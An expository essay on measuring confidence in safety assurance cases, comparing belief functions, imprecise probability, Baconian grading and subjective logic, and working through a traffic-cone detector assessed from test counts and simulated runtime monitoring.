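If every outcome gets an equal probability, that probability depends on how one lists the outcomes, which is a well-known defect. If the list for the untested detector is "safe" and "unsafe", "safe" gets 1/2. If the list is "safe", "minor failure" and "major failure", "safe" gets 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the detector. Under either list, "safe" has a support of 0 and a non-defeat of 1.

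*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) shows that with even priors, a decision can depend on how the possibilities are divided. An investor compares stocks under three economic scenarios and, knowing nothing about which will occur, averages each stock's payoffs. The best stock averages 41 and the runner-up 40.3. The investor then splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. Life on Mars doesn't affect the payoffs, but the first scenario now counts twice, so the runner-up averages 42.5 and the original choice 36.25. If the investor later learned that there is no life on Mars, the original choice would be best again. This is an objection to even priors, not to probability in general. A Bayesian with real information about the scenarios would use that instead, but an assessor of an untested system often has no such information.

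Assigning a probability of 0.5 to each untested claim also causes a problem when claims are combined. Suppose a system is safe only if ten independent claims are all true, and nobody has tested any of them. The probability that all ten are true is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. The assessor would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the system is unsafe without having examined any part of it. Using degrees of support and non-defeat avoids this false certainty, because the conjunction has a support of 0 and a non-defeat of 1, the same as each of the ten claims.

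This result depends partly on the independence assumption, since ten claims that were either all true or all false would have a joint probability of 0.5. The two measures also have a weakness. Most engineers would worry more about a system with ten untested parts than about a system with one, but both systems get a support of 0 and a non-defeat of 1. The engineers' worry depends on knowing that untested parts fail fairly often, and the measures cannot reflect that knowledge until somebody enters it as evidence.

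### Thresholds for approval

A regulator who approves every system whose safety claim has a non-defeat above some threshold, say 0.95, will approve the untested detector, because its non-defeat is 1. This rule would also discourage developers from testing, because a test can lower a non-defeat of 1 but can never raise it.

Few regulators would state such a rule in terms of non-defeat, but they might adopt it in other words. For example, "approve unless someone shows that the system is dangerous" sets a threshold on the support for not-C, and therefore on the non-defeat of C.

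A threshold on support puts the burden of proof on the developer. The untested detector fails at any threshold above 0 and can pass only if its developer produces evidence. A threshold also exposes gaps in larger cases. Suppose a top claim needs ten independent subclaims, of which nine have a support of 0.95 and nobody has examined the tenth. The top claim's support is then 0. An assessor who instead used ordinary probabilities, with 0.95 for each of the nine and 0.5 for the tenth, would get 0.32, which makes the whole case look weak even though only the tenth subclaim lacks evidence.

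A regulator can set minimums for both support and non-defeat. Non-defeat is never lower than support, so its minimum matters only if it is higher than the minimum for support. For example, a regulator that requires support of at least 0.8 and non-defeat of at least 0.95 tolerates some missing evidence but very little evidence of danger.

The burden of proof can keep some good systems off the road because they are hard to test, and this can also lead to deaths. Whether the burden is justified depends on the harms on each side, and comparing those harms usually requires a single number.

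### Decisions that need a single number

Suppose that, on a scale of benefit and harm, releasing the detector is worth 1 if C is true and −4 if C is false, and delaying it is worth 0. (A real risk of fatal crashes would justify assigning a much larger loss than 4.) With an ordinary probability p for C, the expected value of releasing is 5p − 4, so the company should release the detector when p is above 0.8.

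With two numbers, the company must decide how to count the uncommitted belief. Denœux reviews the main methods. The lower value assigns all of it to the worst outcome for the option under consideration, and the upper value assigns all of it to the best. Philippe Smets proposed dividing it evenly among the outcomes it leaves open. The table applies all three methods to the value of releasing.

| Detector | Support, non-defeat | Lower value | Even split | Upper value |
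|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | 0, 1 | −4.00 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| Two conflicting tests | 0.45, 0.55 | −1.75 | −1.50 | −1.25 |
| Passed test | 0.72, 1 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Passed test, field report against C | 0.643, 0.893 | −0.79 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

The upper value favours releasing the untested detector, for the same reason that it would pass a non-defeat threshold. The lower value is the cautious choice, but it does not always use the support for C. If the company is considering withdrawing a detector that may already be preventing crashes, the worst case is that C is true, so the lower value of withdrawing uses the non-defeat of C.

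The Hurwicz rule falls between these extremes by taking a weighted average of the lower and upper values. The weight on the lower value is called the pessimism index. Denœux reports Strat's suggestion that this index can stand for the decision-maker's own probability that the unknown will turn out badly. Under that interpretation, the decision-maker does supply the missing probability, but explicitly and only when making the decision. A theorem by Arrow and Hurwicz also supports the rule in principle. It shows that, under four axioms and some regularity conditions, a choice made in complete ignorance can depend only on the best and worst consequences of each option. One of the axioms, which the investor's average violated, is that splitting a scenario into identical copies should make no difference.

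Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, a paper that dates from 1989, derives the even split from axioms of a different kind. He distinguishes a credal level, at which people hold beliefs, from a pignistic level, at which they act on them (*pignus* is Latin for a bet). Suppose a random device will decide which of two situations a person faces. His central axiom requires the betting probabilities before the draw to be the average of those for the two situations, weighted by their chances. He also requires that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, that impossible outcomes get no probability, and that beliefs which already form a probability stay as they are. Only one conversion satisfies all of this. An outcome x receives a share of the mass m(A) of every set A that contains it:

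betting probability of x = sum of m(A) / (number of outcomes in A)

The even split therefore depends on the list of outcomes again. Smets has moved this problem from belief to decision, where it can do more harm. The passed test leaves 0.28 uncommitted. If the list contains only "safe" and "unsafe", C gets half of that, which raises its betting probability to 0.86. If the assessor divides "unsafe" into three kinds of failure, each with the same loss as before, C gets only a quarter. Its betting probability is then 0.79, and the value of releasing falls from 0.30 to −0.05, so the company would delay.

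*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) points out that the rule assumes the decision-maker is indifferent between an unknown outcome from some set and a lottery worth the average of the outcomes in that set. The rule therefore cannot represent someone who dislikes the unknown more than a known risk. In the table, it gives −1.50 to both the untested detector and the detector with two conflicting tests. For a safety regulator, the lower value seems the better default, with the even split as a check on how much is lost by being cautious.

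### Betting, proof and truth

The standard argument that degrees of belief must be additive uses bets. Suppose an assessor treats support as a fair price, at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. After the two conflicting tests, she will sell tickets on C and not-C for 45 cents each. Exactly one pays out, so she collects 90 cents and pays $1. For the untested detector, she gives both tickets away and loses the whole dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and prices that obey the laws of probability rule one out.

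One reply is that support is the most the assessor should pay for a ticket, not a fair price for it, and non-defeat is the least she should accept for one. After the conflicting tests, she buys at 45 cents and sells at 55, and nobody can guarantee her a loss. For the untested detector, she pays nothing and sells for no less than $1, so in effect she declines to bet. This reply is sound, but delaying the detector is also a decision, so a company cannot always decline to bet.

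Smets accepts the betting argument for decisions but denies that it applies to beliefs, which people can hold when no decision is at stake. His conversion supplies a probability whenever somebody has to act, so no Dutch book is possible at that moment. One can become possible when evidence arrives between bets. Suppose the evidence gives a mass of 0.4 to "safe" and an undivided 0.6 to "minor or major failure". The conversion splits the 0.6 equally, so the betting probabilities are 0.4 for "safe" and 0.3 for each kind of failure. If the assessor then learns that there is no major failure, the whole 0.6 moves to "minor failure", and "safe" stays at 0.4. But her earlier betting probabilities implied 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 for "safe" in that event. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket on "safe" in advance for 57 cents, refundable if there is a major failure, and buy it back for 40 cents once she learns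 there is none. A small side bet on major failure would give the bookmaker a profit in that case too. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) cites a paper by Snow on the vulnerability of Smets's model to Dutch books. The problem is less serious for a single approval than for a regulator who reconsiders a system every month.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a different objection, that the probability of proving a claim is not the probability that it is true. Belief functions measure the probability of proof, but passengers care whether the detector works. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2024) describes a formal version of the probability of proof, in which belief in a statement is the probability of a second statement, made by putting a "box" in front of the first. In an assurance case, the box would mean roughly "the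 evidence establishes that".

Suppose 98 of the company's last 100 similar detectors turned out to be good, and the only test of the new one was worthless. The test gives C a support of 0, but a sensible person would think C is probably true. A defender of the two measures can answer that the company's record is evidence too, and that including it gives a support near 0.98. That answer works when such a record exists, but without one, Pearl's distinction still limits how the numbers may be used. For example, after the passed test, multiplying the uncommitted 0.28 by the harm a crash would cause does not give the expected harm.

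### Sets of probabilities

Many philosophers represent missing evidence with a set of probability functions instead of a single one, an approach called imprecise probability. For the untested detector, the set contains every probability function, so the probability of C ranges from 0 to 1. As in the earlier examples, support is the lower end of the range and non-defeat is the upper end. Imprecise probability and belief functions differ mainly in their rules for updating on new evidence.

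Smith discusses two cases from the philosopher Roger White. In the first, a test tube contains either chemical X or chemical Y, and there is no evidence about which. A test that is right 90 percent of the time, whichever chemical is present, reports X. White thinks it obvious that one should now be 90 percent confident of X. But the set of probabilities still covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, an effect called belief inertia. Bayes' rule raises a prior of 0.01 for X to 0.08, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.99 to 0.999, but the set contains priors as close to 0 and 1 as one likes, so the range does not narrow. One could start with a narrower range, but priors from 0.1 to 0.9 still give anything from 0.5 to 0.99. James Joyce, a defender of imprecise probability, also concedes that choosing a narrower range means acting on evidence one does not have.

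With a belief function, Smith gives X a support of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, although the 0.1 should arguably go to Y, since a wrong report of X means that the tube contains Y. He counts this as a victory, but the 0.9 assumes that the test is as reliable when it reports X as it is overall. By Bayes' rule, that holds only if X and Y were equally likely beforehand. If only one tube in a hundred contains X, most reports of X are wrong. So inertia is partly justified, because the test alone does not settle whether the tube contains X. An assurance case that turns a test's accuracy directly into support needs a reason to think that good systems are not rare.

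White's other case also applies to the detector. An insider knows whether C is true, and the assessor has no idea. The insider writes the true answer, "safe" or "unsafe", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then paints over the heads and tails markings so that nobody can tell which side is which. The coin lands with "safe" showing, so C is true if and only if the coin landed heads. "Heads" and C must therefore now have the same value, although before the toss "heads" had a precise value of 0.5 and C could have had any value from 0 to 1.

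If the assessor uses a set of probabilities, the probability of "heads" takes on C's range. The assessor began with a sharp 0.5 for a fair coin and ends up with no opinion after seeing a word that seems to reveal nothing about how the coin landed. This loss of precision is called dilation. Joyce argues that the word really is relevant to "heads". Smith answers that Joyce explains how the model reaches this result but not why the result is right.

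With belief functions, "heads" stays at 0.5, and the support and non-defeat of C both become 0.5. Smith defends this by treating what the coin shows as testimony from an informed person that has an even chance of being true. But the support for C would also have risen to 0.5 if the coin had shown "unsafe". The assessor can therefore know before the toss that the support will rise whatever the coin shows, which is strange for evidence. Belief functions avoid dilation but have this drawback, which is a good reason not to set an approval threshold anywhere near 0.5.

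Smith also argues that only belief functions let evidence raise the value of a claim without changing the value of its negation. This argument is weak when an assessor reports both support and non-defeat, because raising the support for C from 0 to 0.1 lowers the non-defeat of not-C from 1 to 0.9. The upper probability of not-C falls in the same way.

### Norton's single value for ignorance

The philosopher John Norton represents complete ignorance with a single number other than 0. In *Disbelief as the Dual of Belief* (2007), a person is completely ignorant if swapping every contingent claim (one that logic alone neither proves nor refutes) with its negation would leave their state of mind unchanged. Each of these claims must then have the same value as its negation. Norton also requires that a claim never have a higher value than something it implies.

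Under these conditions, all contingent claims have the same value. "Minor failure" implies "minor or major failure", so its value cannot be higher than that of "minor or major failure". Likewise, "not a minor or major failure" implies "not a minor failure", so its value cannot be higher than that of "not a minor failure". Since each claim has the same value as its negation, "minor or major failure" cannot have a higher value than "minor failure" either, and the two values must be equal. Norton calls this common value I and places it strictly between 0, the value of a contradiction, and 1, the value of a logical truth, but the exact figure has no meaning.

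Ordinary probabilities cannot work like this when there are three or more outcomes. "Minor failure", "major failure" and "minor or major failure" would all need the same value, but the third must be the sum of the other two, so all three would have to be 0 and their negations 1. Norton also rejects sets of probabilities, partly because they describe uncertainty about which probability is right, whereas he wants to describe not knowing which outcome is true.

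Support satisfies both of Norton's conditions for the untested detector, since every contingent claim about it has a support of 0. However, support alone does not distinguish ignorance from contradiction, because "the detector is both safe and unsafe" also has a support of 0. Non-defeat distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the untested claim and 0 for the contradiction. The pair (0, 1) therefore represents ignorance as Norton's I does, much like a third truth value in three-valued logic. Norton's measure describes only the extreme case of no evidence, and an assurance case also needs a rule for what happens when some evidence arrives.

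### Baconian probability

Baconian probability is another scale on which a claim can score zero without its negation gaining any support. It is named after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed judging a hypothesis by the variety of circumstances in which it holds rather than the number of times it has been confirmed. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this into a system of grades in the 1970s. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA report (Graydon, 2016), explains how it works.

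Each field of inquiry has a list of relevant variables, which are kinds of circumstance that have each falsified at least one hypothesis in the field. The investigator puts the most dangerous first and designs a series of tests, each adding one variable to those varied in the test before. For a car's detector, the first test might vary the light, the second the light and the rain, and the third the light, the rain and the traffic. A hypothesis that passes every test up to test i of n has the grade i/n. Repeating the second test a thousand times might reveal that an earlier pass was a mistake, but it can never raise the grade to 3/n, because the repetitions don't vary a new kind of circumstance.

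Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, adapted this to assurance cases as a count of eliminated doubts, like the "4 out of 6" for the medical device's markings. A score of 0/n means that none of the n doubts has been eliminated, which does not count against the claim. In another of their examples, a program has four blocks of instructions, and the claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which raises the score from 0/4 to 3/4. They then consider four more doubts. They eliminate one, about the reasoning, by proof, which brings the total to 4/8. The other three, about the test, remain open: whether the criterion for success was right, whether the results are for the current version, and whether the record of which blocks ran is correct.

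They contrast this with ordinary probability. If one block in a thousand contains such an error, the probability that the program has none is 0.996 before any test and 0.999 afterwards, so the test seems to achieve almost nothing. As in Pearl's distinction, the count gives a better idea of what the test did but omits the fact that such errors are very rare, which a user would want to know.

Unlike support, the count shows how much work remains. Ten untested claims with one doubt each score 0/10, while one such claim scores 0/1. But the count has no second number for evidence against the claim. If a doubt proves right, for instance because the system fails in the cold, Goodenough and colleagues require the developers to fix the system or narrow the claim to temperatures above freezing.

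The count also depends on how an analyst divides the doubts, much as an even prior depends on how one divides the outcomes. The test covers three of the program's four blocks but only one of its two possible paths, so it scores 3/4 if the analyst counts blocks and 1/2 if the analyst counts paths. Goodenough and colleagues accept this and warn against comparing scores directly.

Graydon makes a more basic objection, that a count of doubts is not the kind of number Cohen defined. Cohen's grades are ranks. Like places in a race, they give an order, but they can't be added and don't show how far apart the hypotheses are. The ranking works because the tests come in a fixed order and each includes the earlier ones, so a hypothesis with a higher grade has survived everything that a lower-graded one survived. Counting doubts meets neither condition. Graydon's example has two doubts about a software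 test report: the engineers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Eliminating either doubt gives 1/2, although the first is a serious possibility and the second is almost absurd.

In later work, Goodenough and his colleagues answered that a developer would leave trivial doubts off the list. Graydon replied that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently, as the blocks and paths show. Counts might be useful in practice if most doubts were about equally important, but he knew of no study that had tested this. By his analysis, scores can be compared only between arguments of the same type that face the same ordered list of doubts. Across different types of argument, only the scores for eliminating no doubts and eliminating all of them have a common meaning. A regulator could therefore reasonably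 require n/n, with a written reason for dismissing each doubt, but a pass mark of 80 percent would have no clear meaning.

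## A traffic-cone detector assessed from test counts and runtime data

The car detector in the earlier examples is invented. Herd, Heinemann, Jessica Kelly and João-Vitor Zacchi, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, have worked through a similar case with a program they ran. They assess the component of a driving function that detects traffic cones to help the car recognise a motorway construction site. They begin with an assurance case based on test results and update it while the car drives in a simulator.

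They use subjective logic, a system for calculating with uncertain beliefs that Audun Jøsang built partly on Dempster-Shafer theory.

### Opinions from counts

An opinion about a claim consists of four numbers. Belief (b) is the share committed to the claim, disbelief (d) is the share committed to its negation, and uncertainty (u) is the share committed to neither, so b + d + u = 1. The base rate (a) is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5.

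Belief (b) corresponds to the degree of support, and belief plus uncertainty (b + u) to the degree of non-defeat. An assessor who needs a single probability uses b + a × u, where a is the base rate. This is the earlier formula for a passed test, with a in place of q.

An assessor can choose these numbers by judgement or calculate them from r successes and s failures:

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

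u = W / (r + s + W)

The constant W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. W is usually 2 for a true-or-false claim. With a base rate of 0.5, this has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data.

| Data | Belief (support) | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Non-defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 of 20 found | 0.864 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.955 |
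| 1,900 of 2,000 found | 0.949 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.950 |
| Cone test: 2,334 of 2,440 found | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.957 |

The cone detector missed 106 cones, so its recall, the share of the cones present that it found, was 95.66 percent. The uncertainty is only 0.0008 because the test was large and the formulas calculate uncertainty only from the number of observations. They would give the same 0.0008 if every test image came from the same sunny afternoon, or if the people who marked the cones had overlooked some. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty to the opinion by hand, for instance because they may not know enough about the quality of the dataset, but they give no formula for how much to add.

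The uncertainty of 0.0008, which is the gap between support and non-defeat, is easy to misread even as a measure of sampling error. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, which shows how probable each possible value of the true recall is. Its two parameters are r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, or 2,335 and 107 for the cones. The middle 95 percent of this distribution runs from 0.948 to 0.964, a range about twenty times as wide as the gap. With four times as many cones, the uncertainty would fall to about a quarter, but the range would only halve.

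### A detection rate and a required rate

A belief of 0.956 is reasonable for the claim that the detector will find the next cone, provided that the cone resembles those in the test. But an assurance case usually needs a different claim, that the recall is at least some required value. The Beta distribution gives the probability of that claim:

| Required recall | Probability that the true recall is higher |
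|---|---|
| 0.94 | above 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.956 | 0.53 |
| 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.97 | below 0.001 |

The opinion is (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) in every row. If the requirement were 0.99, a reader who thought the opinion was about meeting the requirement would assign a belief of 0.956 to a claim that is almost certainly false.

An assessor can avoid this mistake by using the Beta distribution that comes with the opinion, which Herd and Heinemann plot, but still has to choose a required value and do the calculation in the table. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) comes closer to doing this by reporting the lower end of the 95 percent range. This is 0.964 for a classifier that recognised 500 of 510 construction signs, and 0.025 for a claim with no evidence, even though that claim's expected value is 0.5. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) say it is often unclear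 how metrics relate to safety requirements, how to choose target values, and how much confidence the results justify.

Unlike the original opinion, the figures from the two-number method in the earlier sections change with the required rate. Suppose the requirement is a recall of 0.95, and the assessor gives a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure) that the test data represent the road. If they do, the claim has a probability of 0.93. If they don't, the test is no evidence for or against it. The support for the claim is then 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.74, the support for its negation is 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.06, and the non-defeat is 0.94. For a requirement of 0.96, support falls to 0.14 and non-defeat to 0.34.

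These figures also depend on treating the 2,440 cones as independent. If the same cone appears in several images, each extra image adds little information. If every ten cones carried only as much information as one, the probability that the recall is above 0.95 would fall from 0.93 to about 0.62.

### What a metric leaves out

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, set out the steps between a metric and a safety claim. What matters is how often the system will do what it guarantees on the road, in conditions that satisfy the design assumptions, and whether this reaches an acceptance criterion. Developers can't observe this beforehand, so they measure a related property on a limited set of test inputs:

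share of test inputs with the measured property ≈ probability of meeting the guarantee on the road

The approximation can fail because the test inputs differ from those on the road, or because the measured property differs from the guaranteed one. For example, a detector with good recall might still miss the one cone that marks a closed lane. Herd and Burton describe assurance uncertainty as not knowing how far the property measured on the test inputs is from the one guaranteed on the road.

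They express doubts about a metric by trust discounting. If t is the belief that the source of an opinion is trustworthy, the discounted opinion is:

b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − t × (b + d)

With t = 0.9, the cone detector's opinion becomes (0.860, 0.039, 0.101). Its support falls from 0.956 to 0.860, and its non-defeat rises slightly, from 0.957 to 0.961, because the observed misses also carry less weight. Under the count formulas, an uncertainty of 0.101 corresponds to about 18 observations, so a ten percent doubt about the dataset raises the uncertainty as much as discarding more than 99 percent of the test data.

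Herd and Burton apply the method to a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98 percent. The count formulas give an opinion of (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). They report a 95 percent range of 0.956 to 0.991 and recommend assuming a recall of 95.6 percent instead of 98. Their Beta distribution puts 99 percent of the probability in that range, and the 95 percent range is 0.962 to 0.989. Their later ranges also fit 99 percent. They then discount the opinion for calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and lower the assumed recall to 94 percent. Finally, they discount for combinations of weather, light and road conditions missing from the dataset. The lower bound falls to 0.91 at 99 percent coverage and to 0.70 at 90 percent.

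The discount for coverage makes sense, because a test gives little evidence about conditions it leaves out. The discount for calibration is harder to justify. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so distort the counts, but a misclassified construction sign already counts as one of the ten misses. They acknowledge that empirical work is still needed to show how well the discounted distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

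### Updating the claim while the car drives

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, introduced safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the safety case. Crossing a threshold counts as evidence against the claim. Lagging indicators record outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators give earlier warning, for instance when a detector makes many low-confidence classifications.

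Herd and Heinemann use a leading indicator for the cone detector. In each frame of the simulated drive, a monitor divides the number of missed cones by the number of cones within a set distance. If the result is at least 0.5, the frame is a violation. The monitor counts good frames and violations over ten frames, and the count formulas convert these two counts into an opinion about the indicator. Ten good frames give (0.833, 0, 0.167), and nine good frames with one violation give (0.75, 0.083, 0.167).

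The update first combines the claim's opinion with the window's opinion by cumulative fusion, which amounts to adding their counts. It then applies a penalty that moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the window's disbelief, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. All the figures below use the simplest such rule, which multiplies the claim's belief by one minus the window's disbelief.

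| Violations in the window | Belief after adding the counts | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.954 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.159 |

The last row shows why Herd and Heinemann want a penalty. Adding counts is the standard Bayesian update for a constant success rate, but after 2,440 test observations, ten bad frames hardly change the result. A detector could fail completely as it entered a construction site, and the belief in the assurance case would stay almost the same. The researchers think a violation needs a prompt response, while the absence of violations is weak evidence that should build up slowly, so they chose responsiveness over an exact Bayesian result.

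Adding counts is slow to respond because it assumes the detector's recall is the same in the test and on the road. Like the penalty, a Bayesian model could respond quickly if it let recall change with conditions, but it would need a probability for each kind of change, which the penalty does not require. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai have proposed using runtime counts to update Bayesian estimates and then recalculating risk across the whole system. Herd and Heinemann think the two approaches could complement each other.

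The penalty's most basic drawback is that the resulting belief is no longer the probability of anything in particular. A single violation among ten frames has the same effect on the cone detector's opinion as changing 195 successful detections into misses, even though nobody observed those misses.

The result also depends on the order of events. Suppose a claim starts with no evidence and the monitor checks 1,000 frames, one of which is a violation. The final belief is 0.996 if the violation comes in the first window and 0.914 if it comes in the last. Adding counts gives 0.997 in both cases. Giving recent failures more weight may be useful for an alarm, but it makes the final belief a poor summary of the detector's record.

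Repeated penalties eventually outweigh the good evidence, so any steady rate of violations, however low, drives belief towards zero. If every window contains one violation, the cone detector's belief falls to 0.41 after ten windows and 0.04 after fifty. Someone might accept that result, since missing half the cones in every tenth frame is bad. With only one violation in 10,000 frames, belief still falls to about 0.1 after 1.2 million frames, less than a day and a half of driving at ten frames a second. An operator would need to reset the opinion or limit how much old evidence it contains.

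How fast belief recovers depends on how much uncertainty the assessor added at the start. Without added uncertainty, belief in the cone detector takes about 440 clean windows to recover from one violation. If the assessor first discounts the opinion with t = 0.9, it takes two windows. The assessor chooses t by judgement, and this choice largely determines how the monitor behaves.

The indicator is also lenient. A detector that missed 40 percent of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, even though the test found a recall of almost 96 percent. Frames without cones count as good, so driving along an empty road raises belief in the detector's ability to find cones. Clean windows can also remove the uncertainty that the assessor added for doubts about the dataset. Starting from the discounted opinion, 100 good frames reduce the uncertainty from 0.101 to 0.017, even if none contains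 a cone.

### The simulated drives

Herd and Heinemann ran the detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, with construction sites in different conditions. In one drive, the detector got several cones wrong, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped with belief in the indicator, then recovered slowly. By the end, the opinion had less uncertainty and lower belief than at the start.

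In one of three shorter comparisons, violations accumulated, and an opinion with high belief and considerable uncertainty moved towards disbelief. In another, which had no violations, uncertainty gradually turned into belief. The third, a short segment at night, supplied too little evidence to remove all the uncertainty.

These runs show that the rule behaves as intended, but they do not test whether a drop in belief predicts danger or whether a fleet operator who acted on it would prevent accidents. The monitor also needs the correct position of every cone to count misses. The simulator supplies these positions, but a car on a real road does not have them, so its developers would need another source of comparison, such as a second sensor.

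The researchers assume that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when a car approaches the same row of cones for several seconds. The same problem arises within a window. If ten frames show nearly the same scene, counting them as one success would be more accurate, giving (0.333, 0, 0.667) instead of (0.833, 0, 0.167). Herd and Heinemann plan to model the correlation between windows. Herd and colleagues, who propagate opinions up through a whole argument, find that independence often fails at design time too, for example when several metrics use the same dataset.

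Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators act only when a drop in confidence persists, so that a brief disturbance does not cause repeated changes of response. When an indicator rarely supplies new data, they suggest raising the uncertainty as the old data age.

### Operators for two kinds of defeater

The penalty comes from an earlier paper, *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), which introduced two challenge operators. Both change the opinion about a claim according to how strongly the assessor believes a defeater. The refuting challenger moves belief to disbelief, and the skeptical challenger moves it to uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann chose the refuting challenger for the runtime update because they consider a violation specific evidence against the claim.

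The next table applies each operator to the cone detector's original opinion, with a defeater that the assessor believes to degree 0.25. It includes trust discounting with t = 0.75 for comparison.

| | Belief (support) | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Non-defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defeater | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.957 |
| Refuting challenger | 0.717 | 0.282 | 0.001 | 0.718 |
| Skeptical challenger | 0.717 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.957 |
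| Trust discounting | 0.717 | 0.033 | 0.251 | 0.967 |

All three lower the support equally, so an assessor who recorded only support could not distinguish them. The skeptical challenger suits an undercutting defeater, such as the possibility that the developers trained the detector on its test recordings. In the earlier example, where the passed test gave a support of 0.72 and a possible leak had a probability of 0.25, the skeptical challenger gives a support of 0.54 and a non-defeat of 1, as does probabilistic argumentation. Trust discounting gives the same result because there was no disbelief to discount. When a test has produced evidence both for and against the claim, trust discounting seems better for a leak, because a leak makes the recorded misses less informative as well as the successes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise treats undercutting defeaters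 as a source of additional doubt about a claim.

The refuting challenger fits rebutting defeaters less well. In the earlier example, where a field report contradicted a passed test, probabilistic argumentation gave C a support of 0.643 and a non-defeat of 0.893. The refuting challenger gives 0.504 and 0.784, because it assigns the whole contradiction to disbelief instead of discarding it. The report therefore overrides the test whenever the two conflict, which a cautious regulator might prefer.

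However, the operator has no effect on an untested claim, because there is no belief to move and the operator leaves uncertainty unchanged. A credible report that the detector is dangerous would therefore leave the opinion at (0, 0, 1). A rebutting defeater should support the claim's negation whether or not the claim itself has support. The runtime update avoids this problem because its fusion step also adds the violations as failures. An assessor who uses the refuting challenger on its own needs to add the counter-evidence separately.

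Engineers do not agree on what a valid defeater does to a claim. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a dissertation by a co-author of the paper on challenge operators, takes the view that a credible defeater shows the claim to be false, not merely uncertain. Diemert distinguishes three ways to interpret defeaters:

- On the eliminative interpretation, resolving a defeater adds belief to the claim. A claim could then reach full belief without any direct support, so Diemert advises developers to provide that support as well.
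- On the deductive interpretation, resolving a defeater only restores the belief it took away.
- On the strict interpretation, any unresolved defeater defeats the claim completely, however weak the defeater is. Some engineers may want this for systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

On the deductive interpretation, a slightly credible defeater against an otherwise unsupported claim moves belief slightly towards rejection. That is right for the field report but wrong for the leaked recordings, which only undercut the test. An assessor therefore needs to record each defeater's type before choosing an operator.

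## An argument that combines several pieces of evidence

Most of the evidence in an assurance case sits several steps below the top claim, so an assessor who has formed an opinion about each test result must still calculate what those opinions imply for the top claim. This calculation is called propagation. In their 2026 paper on compositional semantics, Herd and colleagues represent each claim, assumption and piece of evidence as an opinion in subjective logic, and each link between them as an operation on opinions. They then try the method on a small example.

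The top claim of the example, G1, needs two subclaims, G2 and G3, and also depends on an assumption, A1. G2 states that the developers have mitigated a hazard, and two lower claims, G4 and G5, each offer a reason to believe it. G3 is true if either of two mitigation measures works, and G6 and G7 are the claims about those measures. Nothing supports G5. Three pieces of evidence, Sn1, Sn2 and Sn3, support G4, G6 and G7 respectively.

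### Three ways of combining support

A diagram of an assurance case uses the same arrows for three relations. The claim that a car will slow down for a construction site needs two subclaims, that the car detects the cones and that it brakes in time. If the camera and the radar can each detect the site alone, a subclaim about either one is enough to support the claim that the car detects it. If two teams test the same camera, their results are two sources of evidence for a single claim.

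Subjective logic has an operation for each way of combining evidence. When a claim needs all its subclaims, the assessor multiplies their opinions, much like probabilities. When any one subclaim is enough, the claim fails only if they all fail. When several sources address the same claim, the assessor fuses their opinions, adding up the observations behind them if the sources are independent and averaging the opinions if the sources overlap. The table shows the results of these operations for the opinions (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) and (0.57, 0.30, 0.13), with base rates of 0.5.

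| Relation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims needed | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Either subclaim enough | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two independent sources for one claim | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Two overlapping sources for one claim | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The same inputs can give a belief from 0.49 to 0.90 depending on how the assessor reads the diagram, so misreading it can cause a larger error than a bad test.

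### Doubt about the inferential step

Even perfect evidence may not fully establish a claim, because the reason that links them may be weak. Herd and colleagues handle this with conditional deduction, which requires two more opinions for each step. One is about the conclusion if the premise is true, and the other is about the conclusion if the premise is false. In an earlier paper on a traffic-sign classifier, Herd and colleagues explain the operation as a version of the law of total probability:

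P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion if premise true) + P(not premise) × P(conclusion if premise false)

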